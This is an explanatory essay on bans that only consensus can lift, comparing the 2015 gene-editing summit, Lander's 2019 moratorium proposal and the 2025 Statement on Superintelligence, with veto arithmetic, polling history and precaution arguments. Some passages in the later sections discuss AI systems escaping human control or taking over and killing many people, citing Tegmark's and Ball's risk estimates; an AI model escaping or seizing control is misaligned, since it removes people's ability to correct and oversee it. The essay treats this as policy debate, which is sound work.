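# Technology bans that only consensus can lift: who holds the veto and who bears the burden of proof

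## How a ban that only consensus can lift works

A conditional ban states what must happen before authorities may lift it. Sometimes the condition is broad agreement, among scientists, the public or both, that a technology is safe or acceptable. Scientists, ethicists and campaigners have proposed such bans for heritable genome editing and superintelligence in particular. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to produce a child, so that descendants inherit the change. Superintelligence is AI that would far outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Critics object that agreement may never come, and that any sizeable group of dissenters could then keep the ban in place for ever. Defenders answer that people who cannot agree on an irreversible step should not take it.

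### Three texts

In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China hosted a summit on human gene editing in Washington. Its twelve-member organising committee published its conclusions as the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). The committee wanted laboratory research to go ahead, including research on early embryos, so long as nobody used the edited cells to start a pregnancy. It called clinical use irresponsible "unless and until" the safety and efficacy issues "have been resolved" and "there is broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The second condition applies to each proposed use rather than to the technique as a whole, so a society could in principle accept the correction of one fatal disease and nothing else.

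In March 2019, after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 others proposed that nations allow no clinical use of heritable genome editing for a fixed period, such as five years. After that, a nation could permit a specific use once it had given public notice, discussed the plan internationally, judged the use justified and found a broad societal consensus in favour, which would require more than a simple majority (Macintosh, 2022, *Heritable genome editing and cognitive biases*).

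The third text is the 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the project has "strong public buy-in" and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. The first to sign included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice (O'Brien, 2025). By July 2026 more than 71,000 people had signed.

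Signatories disagree about what the statement means. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". A prohibition works much like a safety standard if developers can meet the condition for lifting it, and is simply a ban if nobody can. Both readings are possible because the 30-word statement lacks the details needed to decide between them.

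### The five parts of the rule

Those details are of five kinds. The default is what stays in force when no one reaches a decision. The exit condition is what must happen before the ban ends. The threshold is the share of those deciding who must agree. The judge is whoever decides whether the exit condition has been met, and the review date, if there is one, is when the judge must reconsider.

| Part | 2015 summit | 2019 Lander proposal | 2025 Statement |
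|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No clinical use; research continues | No clinical use, by voluntary national pledge | No development of superintelligence |
| Exit condition | Safety and efficacy, plus broad societal consensus | After the fixed period: notice, international discussion, evaluation, broad societal consensus | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public buy-in |
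| Threshold | Blank | Above a simple majority; size blank | Blank |
| Judge | Blank | National authorities | Blank |
| Review date | "On a regular basis", no date | End of the fixed period; none afterwards | Blank |

All three texts lack a number. "Broad" and "strong" could mean 60% or 95%. Françoise Baylis, a bioethicist who sat on the 2015 committee and remains a leading advocate of its condition, wrote in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing* (2019) that consensus is not unanimity but "doesn't collapse into majority rule" either, which rules out the two ends of the scale and leaves everything between them. (What consensus means in practice is a dispute of its own.)

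The lack of anyone to judge whether consensus exists may matter more than the lack of a numerical threshold. The 2015 committee acknowledged that each nation has authority over activities on its territory, and it asked the academies to create a continuing international forum, but it gave nobody the job of declaring that consensus existed. In a reply printed with The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don't Expect 'Broad Societal Consensus'*, Baylis wrote that at some time "someone" will have to present and defend the claim that society has settled the matter. A condition that nobody is responsible for is also easy to drop. In November 2018, the organising committee of a second summit recalled the earlier verdict of irresponsibility in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), but, as Baylis noticed, it left out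 the words about societal consensus and called instead for a pathway towards clinical trials.

In 2019, supporters and critics of Lander's proposed moratorium disagreed sharply about whether it would end. Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, had sat with Lander on the 2015 committee but did not sign his proposal. She told BioCentury that a moratorium is "of indefinite length". Defenders writing in The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* called this a straw man, because the proposed moratorium was temporary, and Reints (2019), in *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*, also reported that the signatories wanted no permanent ban. Each side was describing a different part of the plan. The absolute halt would end after about five years, but the requirement of consensus that followed had no end date, so a country that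 never reached consensus would keep forbidding the technique indefinitely. The whole scheme was voluntary, however. The Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later*, written by campaigners who wanted a binding prohibition, records with some disappointment that Lander's group rejected an international ban as "too rigid".

The 2025 Statement is vague on purpose. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate recorded in late 2025, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, called the vagueness "not a bug, but a feature". He compared it to laws against child pornography, where the public first agreed that there should be a ban and experts then worked out what counted as a child and what counted as pornography. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, replied that a law against superintelligence would have to define it, and that any workable definition would probably cover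 systems people want, such as one that solves the outstanding problems of mathematics. The institute's own documents lend his objection some support, because they define superintelligence inconsistently. The Statement's preamble describes systems that beat all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), says "most". Several generations of models could meet the second definition without meeting the first, and the people who drafted the bills of 2026 had to resolve the difference.

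### The arithmetic of blocking

If a share *q* of those deciding must agree before the ban ends, any group that makes up more than 1 − *q* of them can keep it in place. The smallest such group is the blocking minority. Among 100 people, it is 34 when 67 must agree, 26 when 75 must agree, 11 when 90 must agree, and one when all must agree.

The people who block consensus need not share a reason. Tegmark said that the Statement's signatories ranged from a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who feared a loss of control as a security threat, to religious leaders who thought superintelligence harmful to human dignity. A proof of safety that satisfied the former chairman might not satisfy the religious leaders. If the rule counts only positive agreement, people with no opinion also help keep the ban in place, just as people who object do.

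Public opinion on gene editing is close enough to the usual thresholds that the choice of threshold, or a shift of a few points in the polls, would decide whether a ban stood. Macintosh cites a 2018 American poll in which 72% of respondents approved of changing an unborn baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, and a similar poll published in 2020 in which 66% did. The first figure meets a two-thirds threshold but not a three-quarters one. The second meets neither, though it misses two-thirds by less than a percentage point.

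When several bodies must all say yes, wrongful rejections accumulate. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, 1985) compares an organisation in which two evaluators must both approve a project with one in which either can approve it alone. If each evaluator independently approves with probability *p*, both approve with probability *p*², and at least one approves with probability *p*(2 − *p*). If each approves a good project 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, requiring both approvals passes 81% of good projects and 1% of bad ones, while requiring only one passes 99% of good projects and 19% of bad ones.

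So neither rule is better in general. Sah and Stiglitz valued each by its expected output, α*x*₁*f*₁ − (1 − α)*x*₂*f*₂, where α is the proportion of projects that are good, *x*₁ the gain from a good one, *x*₂ the loss from a bad one, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ the chances that the rule lets each kind through. In the example, the double check rejects 18 percentage points more of the good projects than the other rule does, and 18 points more of the bad ones. It is therefore better whenever (1 − α)*x*₂ is larger than α*x*₁, meaning that the expected loss from bad projects exceeds the expected gain from good ones if all are let through. A small chance of an enormous loss can meet that condition, and much of the argument about superintelligence is about whether it does in that case.

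The effect grows quickly with more evaluators. If ten groups each have a veto, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to something safe, the chance that none objects is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so they block it about 65% of the time. Most of these errors come from requiring unanimity. If nine approvals out of ten are enough, the figure drops to 26%, and if eight are enough, it drops to 7%.

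Relaxing the rule lets more dangerous proposals through, and how many more depends on how well the groups recognise danger. If each group would spot a dangerous proposal nine times in ten, almost nothing dangerous passes under any of these rules. If the danger is so obscure that each group has only an even chance of spotting it, a unanimity rule lets through about one dangerous proposal in 1,000, and a rule requiring approval from eight of the ten groups lets through about one in 18.

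The calculation also assumes that the groups err independently. This is its weakest assumption, because groups that read the same papers and headlines tend to err together. If their errors coincided completely, the ten groups would block a safe technology 10% of the time, the same as one group acting alone.

The same multiplication is also an argument for shared vetoes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when any member of a group can act alone, the group acts more often than is best, even if every member wants the common good, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a safe one, there is a 65% chance that at least one will launch it.

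### Why the default matters

This arithmetic favours the ban only because keeping it takes less agreement than lifting it. While the ban is the default, its supporters don't have to win a majority, hold a vote or renew their argument. If 75 people in 100 must agree to lift the ban, it survives even when 74 want it gone. If the same threshold applied to *imposing* the ban, 26 enthusiasts could keep the technology legal against the wishes of the other 74.

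An article in Medical Xpress (2019) criticized the proposed moratorium as "a call for public input – without public input". It objected that scientists would need broad societal consensus to proceed, while a handful of them could ask for a halt without any. The objection has some force, though Lander's group could only propose the moratorium, and governments would have had to impose it.

In practice the law may reduce the asymmetry. Macintosh considers a five-year moratorium enacted by the US Congress and finds that Congress could not require a two-thirds or three-quarters vote for repeal, because one legislature cannot bind the next. A later Congress could repeal the ban by simple majority in both houses, though ending a Senate filibuster would take 60 votes. It could also let the ban lapse by doing nothing, so inaction would favour the technology. Macintosh still expects a supermajority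 rule to return informally, because legislators who want re-election would keep renewing the moratorium until polls showed strong support.

### What the two sides dispute

Critics mainly argue that the condition cannot be met. The law professor R. Alta Charo, who helped to organise the 2018 summit, accused opponents of using the 2015 language to demand an "indefinite moratorium", and called a global consensus "simply impossible", whether measured by polling or by voting. Ball made a more specific complaint about AI in an exchange that the blogger Zvi reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He wrote that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply said never, but he objected to "until proven safe" because he did not see how the research that might prove it could continue under the prohibition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher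 who had signed, was surprised because he had taken the clause for a concession to people like Ball.

Defenders of the consensus condition say it can be met. Baylis cites the rule that stops research on human embryos after 14 days as a broad societal consensus that people achieved. She expects another to be slow and always fragile, but considers the slowness proper because the human genome belongs to everyone. Tegmark argues that anyone who rejects the Statement accepts that companies may build superintelligence with no real agreement that anyone can control it or that people want it. He would ask AI developers to satisfy independent experts first, as makers of medicines and aircraft must.

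Many of the questions about these bans are factual, such as whether people ever reach agreement on a contested technology while it is forbidden, and whether bans of this type have ended when the evidence changed. Others concern values and institutional design. How much worse is it to wrongly permit a technology than to wrongly refuse it, and does the answer change when nobody can reverse the permission? Should the people who want to proceed have to produce the evidence, or the people who want to stop them? If the parties never agree, who decides, by what majority, and on what date?

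## The case that a consensus condition is a permanent ban

People may fail to agree about a forbidden technology because agreement is hard. Macintosh, a law professor at Santa Clara University who writes about assisted reproduction, argues that a ban on heritable genome editing would itself help prevent the agreement needed to lift it.

Macintosh tests the idea on a sympathetic case. Some couples carry mutations that cause serious single-gene diseases, such as cystic fibrosis or Huntington's, and embryo screening has already failed them because they produce few or no unaffected embryos. She supposes that editing could replace the mutation with a common, harmless sequence, and that the US Congress has enacted a renewable five-year moratorium like the one Lander's group proposed. She then asks whether public support for editing could ever grow enough to end the moratorium.

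### How a ban could keep itself in place

Macintosh's argument starts from status quo bias, the preference for an existing state of affairs because it exists. Some reluctance to change is sensible, since switching takes effort and the new arrangement may turn out worse. But people also weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and they regret a bad outcome more when it follows from something they did than from something they left alone. The psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall, on whose work she draws, add that people tend to assume whatever exists is good and whatever has lasted is better still. Both assumptions favor sexual reproduction and the unedited human genome over genome editing, which no clinic offers.

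The second factor is negativity bias, the tendency of bad information to count for more than good. People remember it longer and find it more believable. In one German experiment, some participants read that 20% of marriages end within ten years, and others that 80% last longer. The statements are equivalent, but the first group rated its statement as more truthful than the second group did. Much of what the public has heard about heritable editing concerns He Jiankui, whom other scientists condemned and a Chinese court sent to prison. Macintosh expects the bad impression to last, and to attach to the technique and even to the children.

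Enough healthy births could outweigh one scandal, because they might make edited children seem ordinary. A moratorium prevents those births, so nobody meets the children or reads about their parents. Meanwhile the moratorium becomes part of the status quo, and people favour it as they do other existing laws. It also makes the technique look suspect. Macintosh draws here on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who argued that voters treat a well-publicised law as evidence of what other people value, because legislators seeking re-election have good reason to find out. Voters then move their own views towards the law. Support for the technique doesn't grow, so legislators see no consensus and renew the moratorium, and the process repeats over the next five years.

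Lander's plan adds another obstacle by requiring consensus both on the particular use and on whether to edit heritable DNA at all. Macintosh cites psychologists who argue that people judge a mixture of good and bad more harshly than their separate judgments of its parts would suggest. A voter could welcome the correction of cystic fibrosis but still oppose editing as a whole because of designer babies.

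Psychologists have tested the separate biases, but the full cycle Macintosh describes is a prediction. She does not compare opinion in a country that adopted a moratorium with opinion in a similar country that did not. The 2018 and 2020 polls also found that most Americans approved of editing to treat serious disease at birth, despite these biases. Her argument therefore works best against a high threshold, because a few points of extra reluctance matter much more if the ban ends only at 75% support than if a bare majority is enough.

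Early births could also reduce acceptance of the technique. If the first authorised trial produced a sick child, negativity bias would lead people to hold that against the technique for years. A ban that delayed the trial until the method was safer might then have helped people eventually accept it.

### In vitro fertilisation

Macintosh's main example of births changing public opinion is in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to the womb. She writes that polls in the 1970s indicated that 85% of respondents wanted it banned. Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born in England in July 1978. Millions more followed, and Macintosh considers a ban unthinkable now.

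The 85% figure is doubtful. Macintosh took it from *Human Cloning* (Eibert 2002), the transcript of a talk by a trial lawyer and advocate for infertility patients. Eibert said that over 85% of the American public had thought IVF should be outlawed, but he named no polling organisation, date or question. He wanted to show that hostility to cloning would fade as hostility to IVF had.

Polls taken just after the birth, by contrast, found majority support for IVF. In a Gallup survey of 4–7 August 1978, 60% of Americans favoured IVF and 28% opposed it, according to Kiefer (2003), in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*. Some 53% said they would use it themselves if they wanted a child and could not otherwise have one. The number 85% does appear in a Harris poll of 1,501 American women that month, as the share who thought IVF should be an option for couples otherwise unable to have children, according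 to an ethics board's 1979 report to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW). Someone may have reversed the figure's meaning in retelling it, but that is a guess.

Public opinion may have been much worse before Brown's birth. Bailey's *From yuck to yippee*, a magazine column on how the public comes to accept new technology, cites a 1969 Harris poll in which a majority of Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". Bailey says this revulsion quickly gave way to approval. The Center for Genetics and Society calls this sort of story an attempt to rewrite history, and says the public reacted to the birth with "fascination and approval". They could both be right, because Bailey's account mostly concerns the years before the birth and the Center's concerns the weeks after it. But people can believe something offends God without wanting the law to forbid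 it, and a 1969 poll cannot show what Americans thought in the spring of 1978.

If Bailey is right about the change, a single healthy baby moved opinion within weeks, which is the mechanism Macintosh describes, working faster than her argument requires. But the baby was born in England, so an American ban would not have prevented the birth or kept the baby's photograph out of American newspapers. A ban can cut off this kind of evidence only if nearly every country capable of using the technique forbids it, or if people pay little attention to what happens abroad. Genome editing is closer to that situation than IVF was, because many countries already prohibit its use in reproduction.

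The better-documented polls give critics a stronger example than the 85% figure. If the United States had banned IVF until two-thirds of adults approved of it, the 60% support in Gallup's survey would not have lifted the ban, even though supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. Leaving out the undecided would have raised support to 68%, just above the threshold. In Australia, support for IVF for infertile married couples rose as the procedure became familiar, but only from an already high 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*.

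In the Harris poll, 85% of the women wanted IVF to be an option for infertile couples, but 63% wanted it banned as standard medical practice until researchers had determined whether it made birth defects more likely. Only 24% wanted it available at once. Those who supported the ban wanted it to depend on evidence of safety, not public agreement. Macintosh similarly recommends that the US Food and Drug Administration be free to consider proposals for clinical trials of genome editing, and to refuse them until the technique is safe enough to try.

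### The reversal test

Macintosh also cites the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 as a way of detecting status quo bias. The test applies to someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity. If they think decreasing it would also be bad, they are committed to the view that the present level is about the best available, and they should give a reason for that view. If they can't, status quo bias becomes a likely explanation.

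Almost nobody would want more people to be born with Huntington's disease, but the present number is hardly ideal either. Someone who opposes reducing that number by genome editing must therefore object to the method, its risks or its wider effects. Such objections may be good, and the test helps to make them explicit.

A ban is either in force or not, so it has no level to raise or lower, but one can reverse the starting point. Suppose clinics had been correcting the Huntington's mutation for forty years, with good results, and someone proposed stopping them until a broad consensus favoured starting again. Most people would probably refuse. That alone would not show that they are biased if they support a ban today, because in the imagined world they have forty years of evidence.

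A fairer comparison keeps the evidence the same, as it would be if Congress had let a moratorium lapse last month through an oversight and nobody had yet used the technique. Anyone who would require broad consensus to end the moratorium but not to restore it is giving the ban an advantage, and needs a reason for it other than the facts about the technology.

The costs and risks of a transition can justify keeping the status quo, as Bostrom and Ord accepted. Someone who opposes building superintelligence but doesn't want to make today's AI less capable can argue that a mistake in the first direction is harder to reverse, because developers can restore a capability they have removed but may be unable to regain control of a system that escapes it. If that is true, the argument meets the test.

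### Disagreements that healthy births would not settle

Macintosh blames psychology for much of the opposition, so she can expect minds to change as healthy children are born. Carolyn Riley Chapman, a bioethicist at New York University with a doctorate in genetics, gives a different reason to doubt that consensus will come. She argues in an essay for The Hastings Center that people in plural societies start from moral views that do not converge.

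Some people, for instance, give an embryo the same moral status as a person and so think it wrong to destroy the embryos doctors do not select. A record of healthy births does not address their objection. Others fear that editing would devalue the lives of disabled people. People who accept editing for serious disease would still have to agree on which diseases are serious, and Chapman asks whether a raised risk of cancer in adulthood would qualify. The same edit might also bring one person into the normal range and enhance another.

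The history of IVF supports her point. Macintosh notes that the Catholic Church still rejects the procedure after more than forty years and at least eight million births. IVF became ordinary despite this disagreement because governments did not require it to be resolved before permitting the procedure.

In *Editing the Human Genome*, written for the Heinrich Böll Foundation in 2020, the philosopher Alexandre Erler discussed Baylis's view that consensus requires dissenters to feel able to stop opposing a decision without feeling morally compromised. He doubted that people who see heritable editing as a new eugenics could ever do so. If they cannot, a rule that requires consensus gives a minority what he called a "naysayer's veto", which he thought hard to reconcile with democratic government.

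Erler thought safety concerns justified prohibiting reproductive editing for the time being. He accepted that scientists could adopt a supermajority rule for themselves to earn public trust, but he objected to imposing one as public policy. He argued that even a supermajority requirement needs a reason to apply to heritable editing and not to other contentious work, such as embryonic stem cell research or artificial intelligence. Five years later, the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* asked for something similar in AI. AI is therefore no longer an example of inconsistency, but the demand for special treatment there does not justify the one for heritable editing.

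Baylis, replying to Chapman, called this sort of pessimism unnecessary because societies have reached consensus before. She cited the 14-day limit on embryo research and the prohibition on reproductive cloning. Her examples show that people with different moral outlooks can agree on a common rule, and the 14-day limit even allows some research that many people dislike. But in neither case did a society lift a ban because consensus had formed, which is what critics doubt will happen.

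Official bodies have moved partly towards the critics' position. *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing*, written by organisers of a Dutch public dialogue, describes how international reports since 2015 have shifted from calling for broad consensus to setting out strict regulation and conditions for acceptable use. The organisers think it is still worth asking the public whether to use the technique at all.

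### Ball's objection to "until proven safe"

An AI ban might more directly prevent its own exit condition from being met, by stopping the research that could meet it, as Ball feared. If researchers may not build the systems they would have to show to be safe, the evidence may never arrive, and a ban that can be lifted only with that evidence would then never end. Ball did not conclude in his exchange with Kokotajlo that the ban would be permanent, but a reader commenting under Zvi's post did. The reader asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's two conditions, and called them an excuse to suppress AI "more or less forever".

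Ball said he would have stayed silent about "we shouldn't do this ever," although a ban with an exit sounds milder than a ban without one. He said this after granting that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense. On that comparison, "never" is a moral declaration that nobody has to administer, while "until proven safe" implies that someone will decide what counts as proof and which experiments may go ahead in the meantime. That would explain why Ball minded the condition more than the ban. Zvi agreed with Kokotajlo that the drafters probably meant the condition as a concession, and suspected that Ball would have objected to "never" as well, in different words.

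"Until proven safe" is also Ball's paraphrase. The Statement's condition is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, a demanding standard that need not mean proof. Zvi, who signed it, does not think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept reducing the risk to a very low level. He also reads the prohibition as covering only work with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, which would let most AI research continue.

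Whether this answers Ball depends on how much researchers can learn about a superintelligent system from weaker ones. Evidence can build up during the ban if methods that control weaker systems also control stronger ones, but researchers cannot get the last part of it if the important failures appear only in systems the ban prohibits. The 2015 gene-editing committee partly addressed a milder version of this problem by expressly allowing laboratory research, which the Statement does not do.

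### Why a legislature could still repeal it

The best reply to the charge of permanence is that a later Congress could repeal a moratorium by simple majority, whatever threshold the first one had set. Lawyers call an attempt to bind future legislatures legislative entrenchment, and Macintosh considers a determined version of it: the moratorium renews itself every five years, and the supermajority rule for repeal can itself be repealed only by a supermajority. She concludes, with most legal scholars, that even this would be unconstitutional. (Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule are prominent dissenters from that view.)

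Only a constitutional amendment would bind later Congresses. The usual route requires two-thirds of both houses to propose one and three-quarters of the states to ratify it. Repealing it would be just as hard, and 13 of the 50 states could block the repeal by refusing to ratify it. Nobody has proposed such an amendment for genome editing. A consensus condition in an ordinary statute is therefore more a statement of intent, because a later Congress could repeal it without any consensus having been reached.

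Macintosh answers that politicians would apply a supermajority test informally, by watching the polls, even if no law required it. Members of Congress could even pledge in advance to apply it. She thinks they would be especially afraid of being blamed for a single injured child, even if the same decision spared many others from disease.

This is plausible, but it weakens the claim of permanence. Politicians who follow polls have no fixed threshold, and some would presumably act on 60% support, particularly if patients' families campaigned and opponents had lost interest. They might also refuse at 80% if the remaining 20% were the people who chose candidates based on the issue. Such pressure affects many laws without a consensus condition. The condition adds a public standard that opponents can quote at any legislator who wants to lift the ban before it is met.

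Treaties can be harder to undo. Under general treaty law, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, and a state can normally leave only as the treaty provides or with the other parties' consent. Congress could override a treaty within American law by passing a later statute, but the United States would still breach its obligations to other countries. A treaty that required every party's agreement to end a ban, and allowed no withdrawal, would come close to giving each party the permanent veto that critics describe.

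However, many treaties allow withdrawal. The Oviedo Convention of 1997, a Council of Europe treaty that forbids making heritable changes to the human genome, lets a party leave by giving notice. Lander's group asked only for voluntary national pledges, which a government could abandon even more easily.

The problem is harder for a ban on superintelligence, because a prohibition in one country would do little if developers elsewhere carried on. If countries could easily leave the agreement, one capable state could defeat its purpose, but making it hard to leave would again risk the ban outlasting the reasons for it. Ball feared that stopping development worldwide would require a global body with almost unchecked power. Zvi doubted that the only alternative to such a body was building superintelligence as soon as possible, but he did not describe a third arrangement in detail.

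## The case that dissent should be enough to keep a ban in force

Defenders of a consensus condition rarely say that one objector should be able to stop a technology, and Baylis rules out requiring unanimity. But any threshold above one half lets a minority overrule a majority. Defenders think this is right when a mistake would be permanent and would harm people who never agreed to the risk.

### Harms that nobody can undo

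Tegmark thinks the usual way of regulating technology has worked well. After people died in car crashes, for example, governments required seat belts and speed limits. In the debate that Shapira hosted, he argued that this method fails when even one mistake would be unacceptable, which is why nobody may buy a hydrogen bomb. He considers superintelligence even more dangerous. By the estimates he cited, about 1% of Americans would survive even the worst nuclear war with Russia, whereas people who lost control of a superintelligence might never regain it. Prince Harry, who also signed the Statement, wrote that "there is no second chance" in the comment that Hardin published.

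Ball would rather let courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, but he conceded that this would not work for the largest disasters. A pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage would bankrupt OpenAI and leave most victims without compensation. Tegmark argued that if everyone were dead, the company would have no one to pay.

Ball and Tegmark disagreed far more about probability. Ball put the chance of AI systems taking control and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if companies remain free to release whatever they build. A rule that weighs expected harms against expected benefits leads to opposite conclusions depending on which of them is right.

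### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, make an argument that hardly depends on the exact probability of ruin. They start from the mathematics of gambling and insurance, where ruin means an irrecoverable loss. A gambler who has lost everything cannot keep playing, however good the next bet is.

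Small risks of ruin add up if people keep taking them. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If *p* is one in 10,000, ruin becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 exposures and 99% likely after about 46,000. A society that accepts one such risk because it is small has the same reason to accept the next.

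Taleb and his co-authors also argue that the harm is infinite. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts, and extinction lasts for ever. An infinite harm multiplied by any non-zero probability is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. Where ruin is possible, they recommend "obstructionism and policy inaction", which comes close to defending the blocking minority outright.

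Nassim Taleb and his co-authors apply the precautionary principle only to irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system. They exclude vaccination, and also small-scale nuclear power, because even a terrible nuclear accident would stay local. They include genetically modified crops because the plants can breed with wild relatives, and nobody can then separate the two. To critics who say that by this logic nobody should cross the road, they answer that one pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else.

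A ban justified by infinite harm could never end, whatever its exit condition, because nobody can show that the probability of disaster is exactly zero. Taleb and colleagues avoid this result by treating some risks as practically zero, but then the size of the probability matters. Banning advanced AI would also carry an infinite expected harm if the technology had any chance of preventing extinction from another cause, such as an engineered pandemic.

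The argument from repetition is stronger, though it depends on the risk not falling quickly. If the first exposure carried a one in 10,000 chance of ruin and each later exposure were half as risky as the one before, the total chance of ruin would never exceed two in 10,000.

The argument from ruin fits heritable genome editing poorly. A harmful edit would pass only to the child's descendants, one generation at a time, and doctors could stop making it once they noticed the harm. That could be disastrous for a family, but it is not ruin in Taleb's sense, so the case for a veto over gene editing needs other support.

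### Lives lost during the delay

Delay also does irreversible harm. If a banned technology would have cured a disease, lifting the ban later cannot help the people who have already died of it.

Taleb and his co-authors met this objection from people who argued that genetically modified crops would prevent famine. They compared that argument to urging the poor to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and added that hunger has safer remedies, such as turning less American corn into ethanol. The safer remedies matter more than the comparison, because the harm a ban does depends on what people can do without the banned technology. Tegmark makes a similar reply about AI. He would keep controllable tools, including self-driving cars and the protein-folding program AlphaFold, and would rather have safe superintelligence in 20 years than rush to build it in three.

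In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with roulette. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In a hypothetical case where someone has 40 years left to live and a successful superintelligence would give them 400, the gamble raises their life expectancy whenever the chance of success is above 10%.

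This result depends on counting only people who are alive now. In a forum post sharing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that he had set aside the aim of minimising extinction risk, and that the best timing overall would depend on factors he had not covered. His earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* gave that aim priority. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, which argues against the essay, says it held that preventing extinction matters far more than faster progress because extinction also removes everyone who might have lived later.

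The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. Each patient chooses whether to have a dangerous operation, but this one would be performed on everyone, including those who had refused. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom discusses his own chances of living from 58 to 65 and calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

### A risk that everyone shares

In an interview for The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), Tegmark said that a decision this large should not belong to "unelected tech nerds" and that everybody needs a say in it. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether it approved. Baylis similarly writes in Issues in Science and Technology that the human genome, "metaphorically speaking, belongs to all of us". She and Marcy Darnovsky,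 who heads the Center for Genetics and Society, think the public should decide whether to edit future generations before anyone works out how to do so ethically, and they object that experts have skipped to the question of how.

These are good arguments against letting a few people decide for everyone, but a majority vote would avoid that problem. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. If that figure is right, a simple majority vote could pass the ban Tegmark wants.

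The argument for letting a minority keep a ban in force also requires the premise that a majority may not expose other people to a grave danger that those people refuse to accept. Medicine follows a similar rule, since nine patients cannot vote to enrol a tenth in a drug trial. That trial can go ahead without the tenth patient, but nobody could opt out of the dangers of a superintelligence, so the only way to respect a refusal is for everyone to wait.

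Taken strictly, the premise that no one may endanger others without their consent would forbid much of ordinary life, including driving and running factories. Defenders therefore have to limit it to very serious risks, which would surely include extinction. They must also explain why a minority may deny everyone else the technology's benefits. They can answer that withholding a benefit is less wrong than inflicting a harm, but people who judge policies only by their results will not accept that distinction.

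The premise gives weaker support to a veto over gene editing. The medical risk falls mainly on the edited child, who cannot consent under any voting rule. The dangers Baylis describes for everyone else are social, such as greater inequality, new kinds of discrimination and a return of eugenics. They could affect people who never use the technique, but governments have other ways to fight them, and their size depends on how many parents use editing and for what. These dangers are a strong reason to consult the public, but a weaker reason to let a minority stop the correction of one fatal disease.

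### People who stand to gain

Fourteen months after the 2015 summit, a committee of the American academies concluded that clinical trials of heritable editing should be allowed for compelling reasons under strict oversight. The committee dropped the requirement of societal consensus. Baylis (2017), in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus*, named two likely motives, scientific prestige and "a highly lucrative commercial market". She later suggested that the real reason scientists dislike the condition is that it would make them share power. She offered no direct evidence of the committee members' motives.

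Other defenders share the suspicion. Scientific American's *Should We Alter the Human Genome?* objected to letting people who hope to run the experiments frame the debate. Taleb and his co-authors did not want consumers to suffer for the mistakes of Monsanto executives focused on quarterly profits.

Conflicts of interest are a good reason to appoint different judges, and Tegmark wants experts with no money at stake. But opponents have interests too, so such conflicts are a poor reason to give them a veto. Ball imagined a panel of union representatives and other stakeholders rejecting a beneficial AI model because it threatened jobs, even though nobody on the panel thought it would take over the world. Tegmark agreed that this could happen.

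### When the most optimistic actor decides

The unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, is a similar worry that doesn't depend on anyone having bad motives. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, several actors can each launch a project alone, and each one's estimate of its value is the true value *V* plus a random error.

If *V* is negative, an actor goes ahead only when its error is large enough to make the project look good. This happens with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*), where *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no greater than *x*. Among *N* independent actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and *V* is −1. Each actor then has a 16% chance of mistakenly going ahead, but the chance that at least one of five actors does so is 58%.

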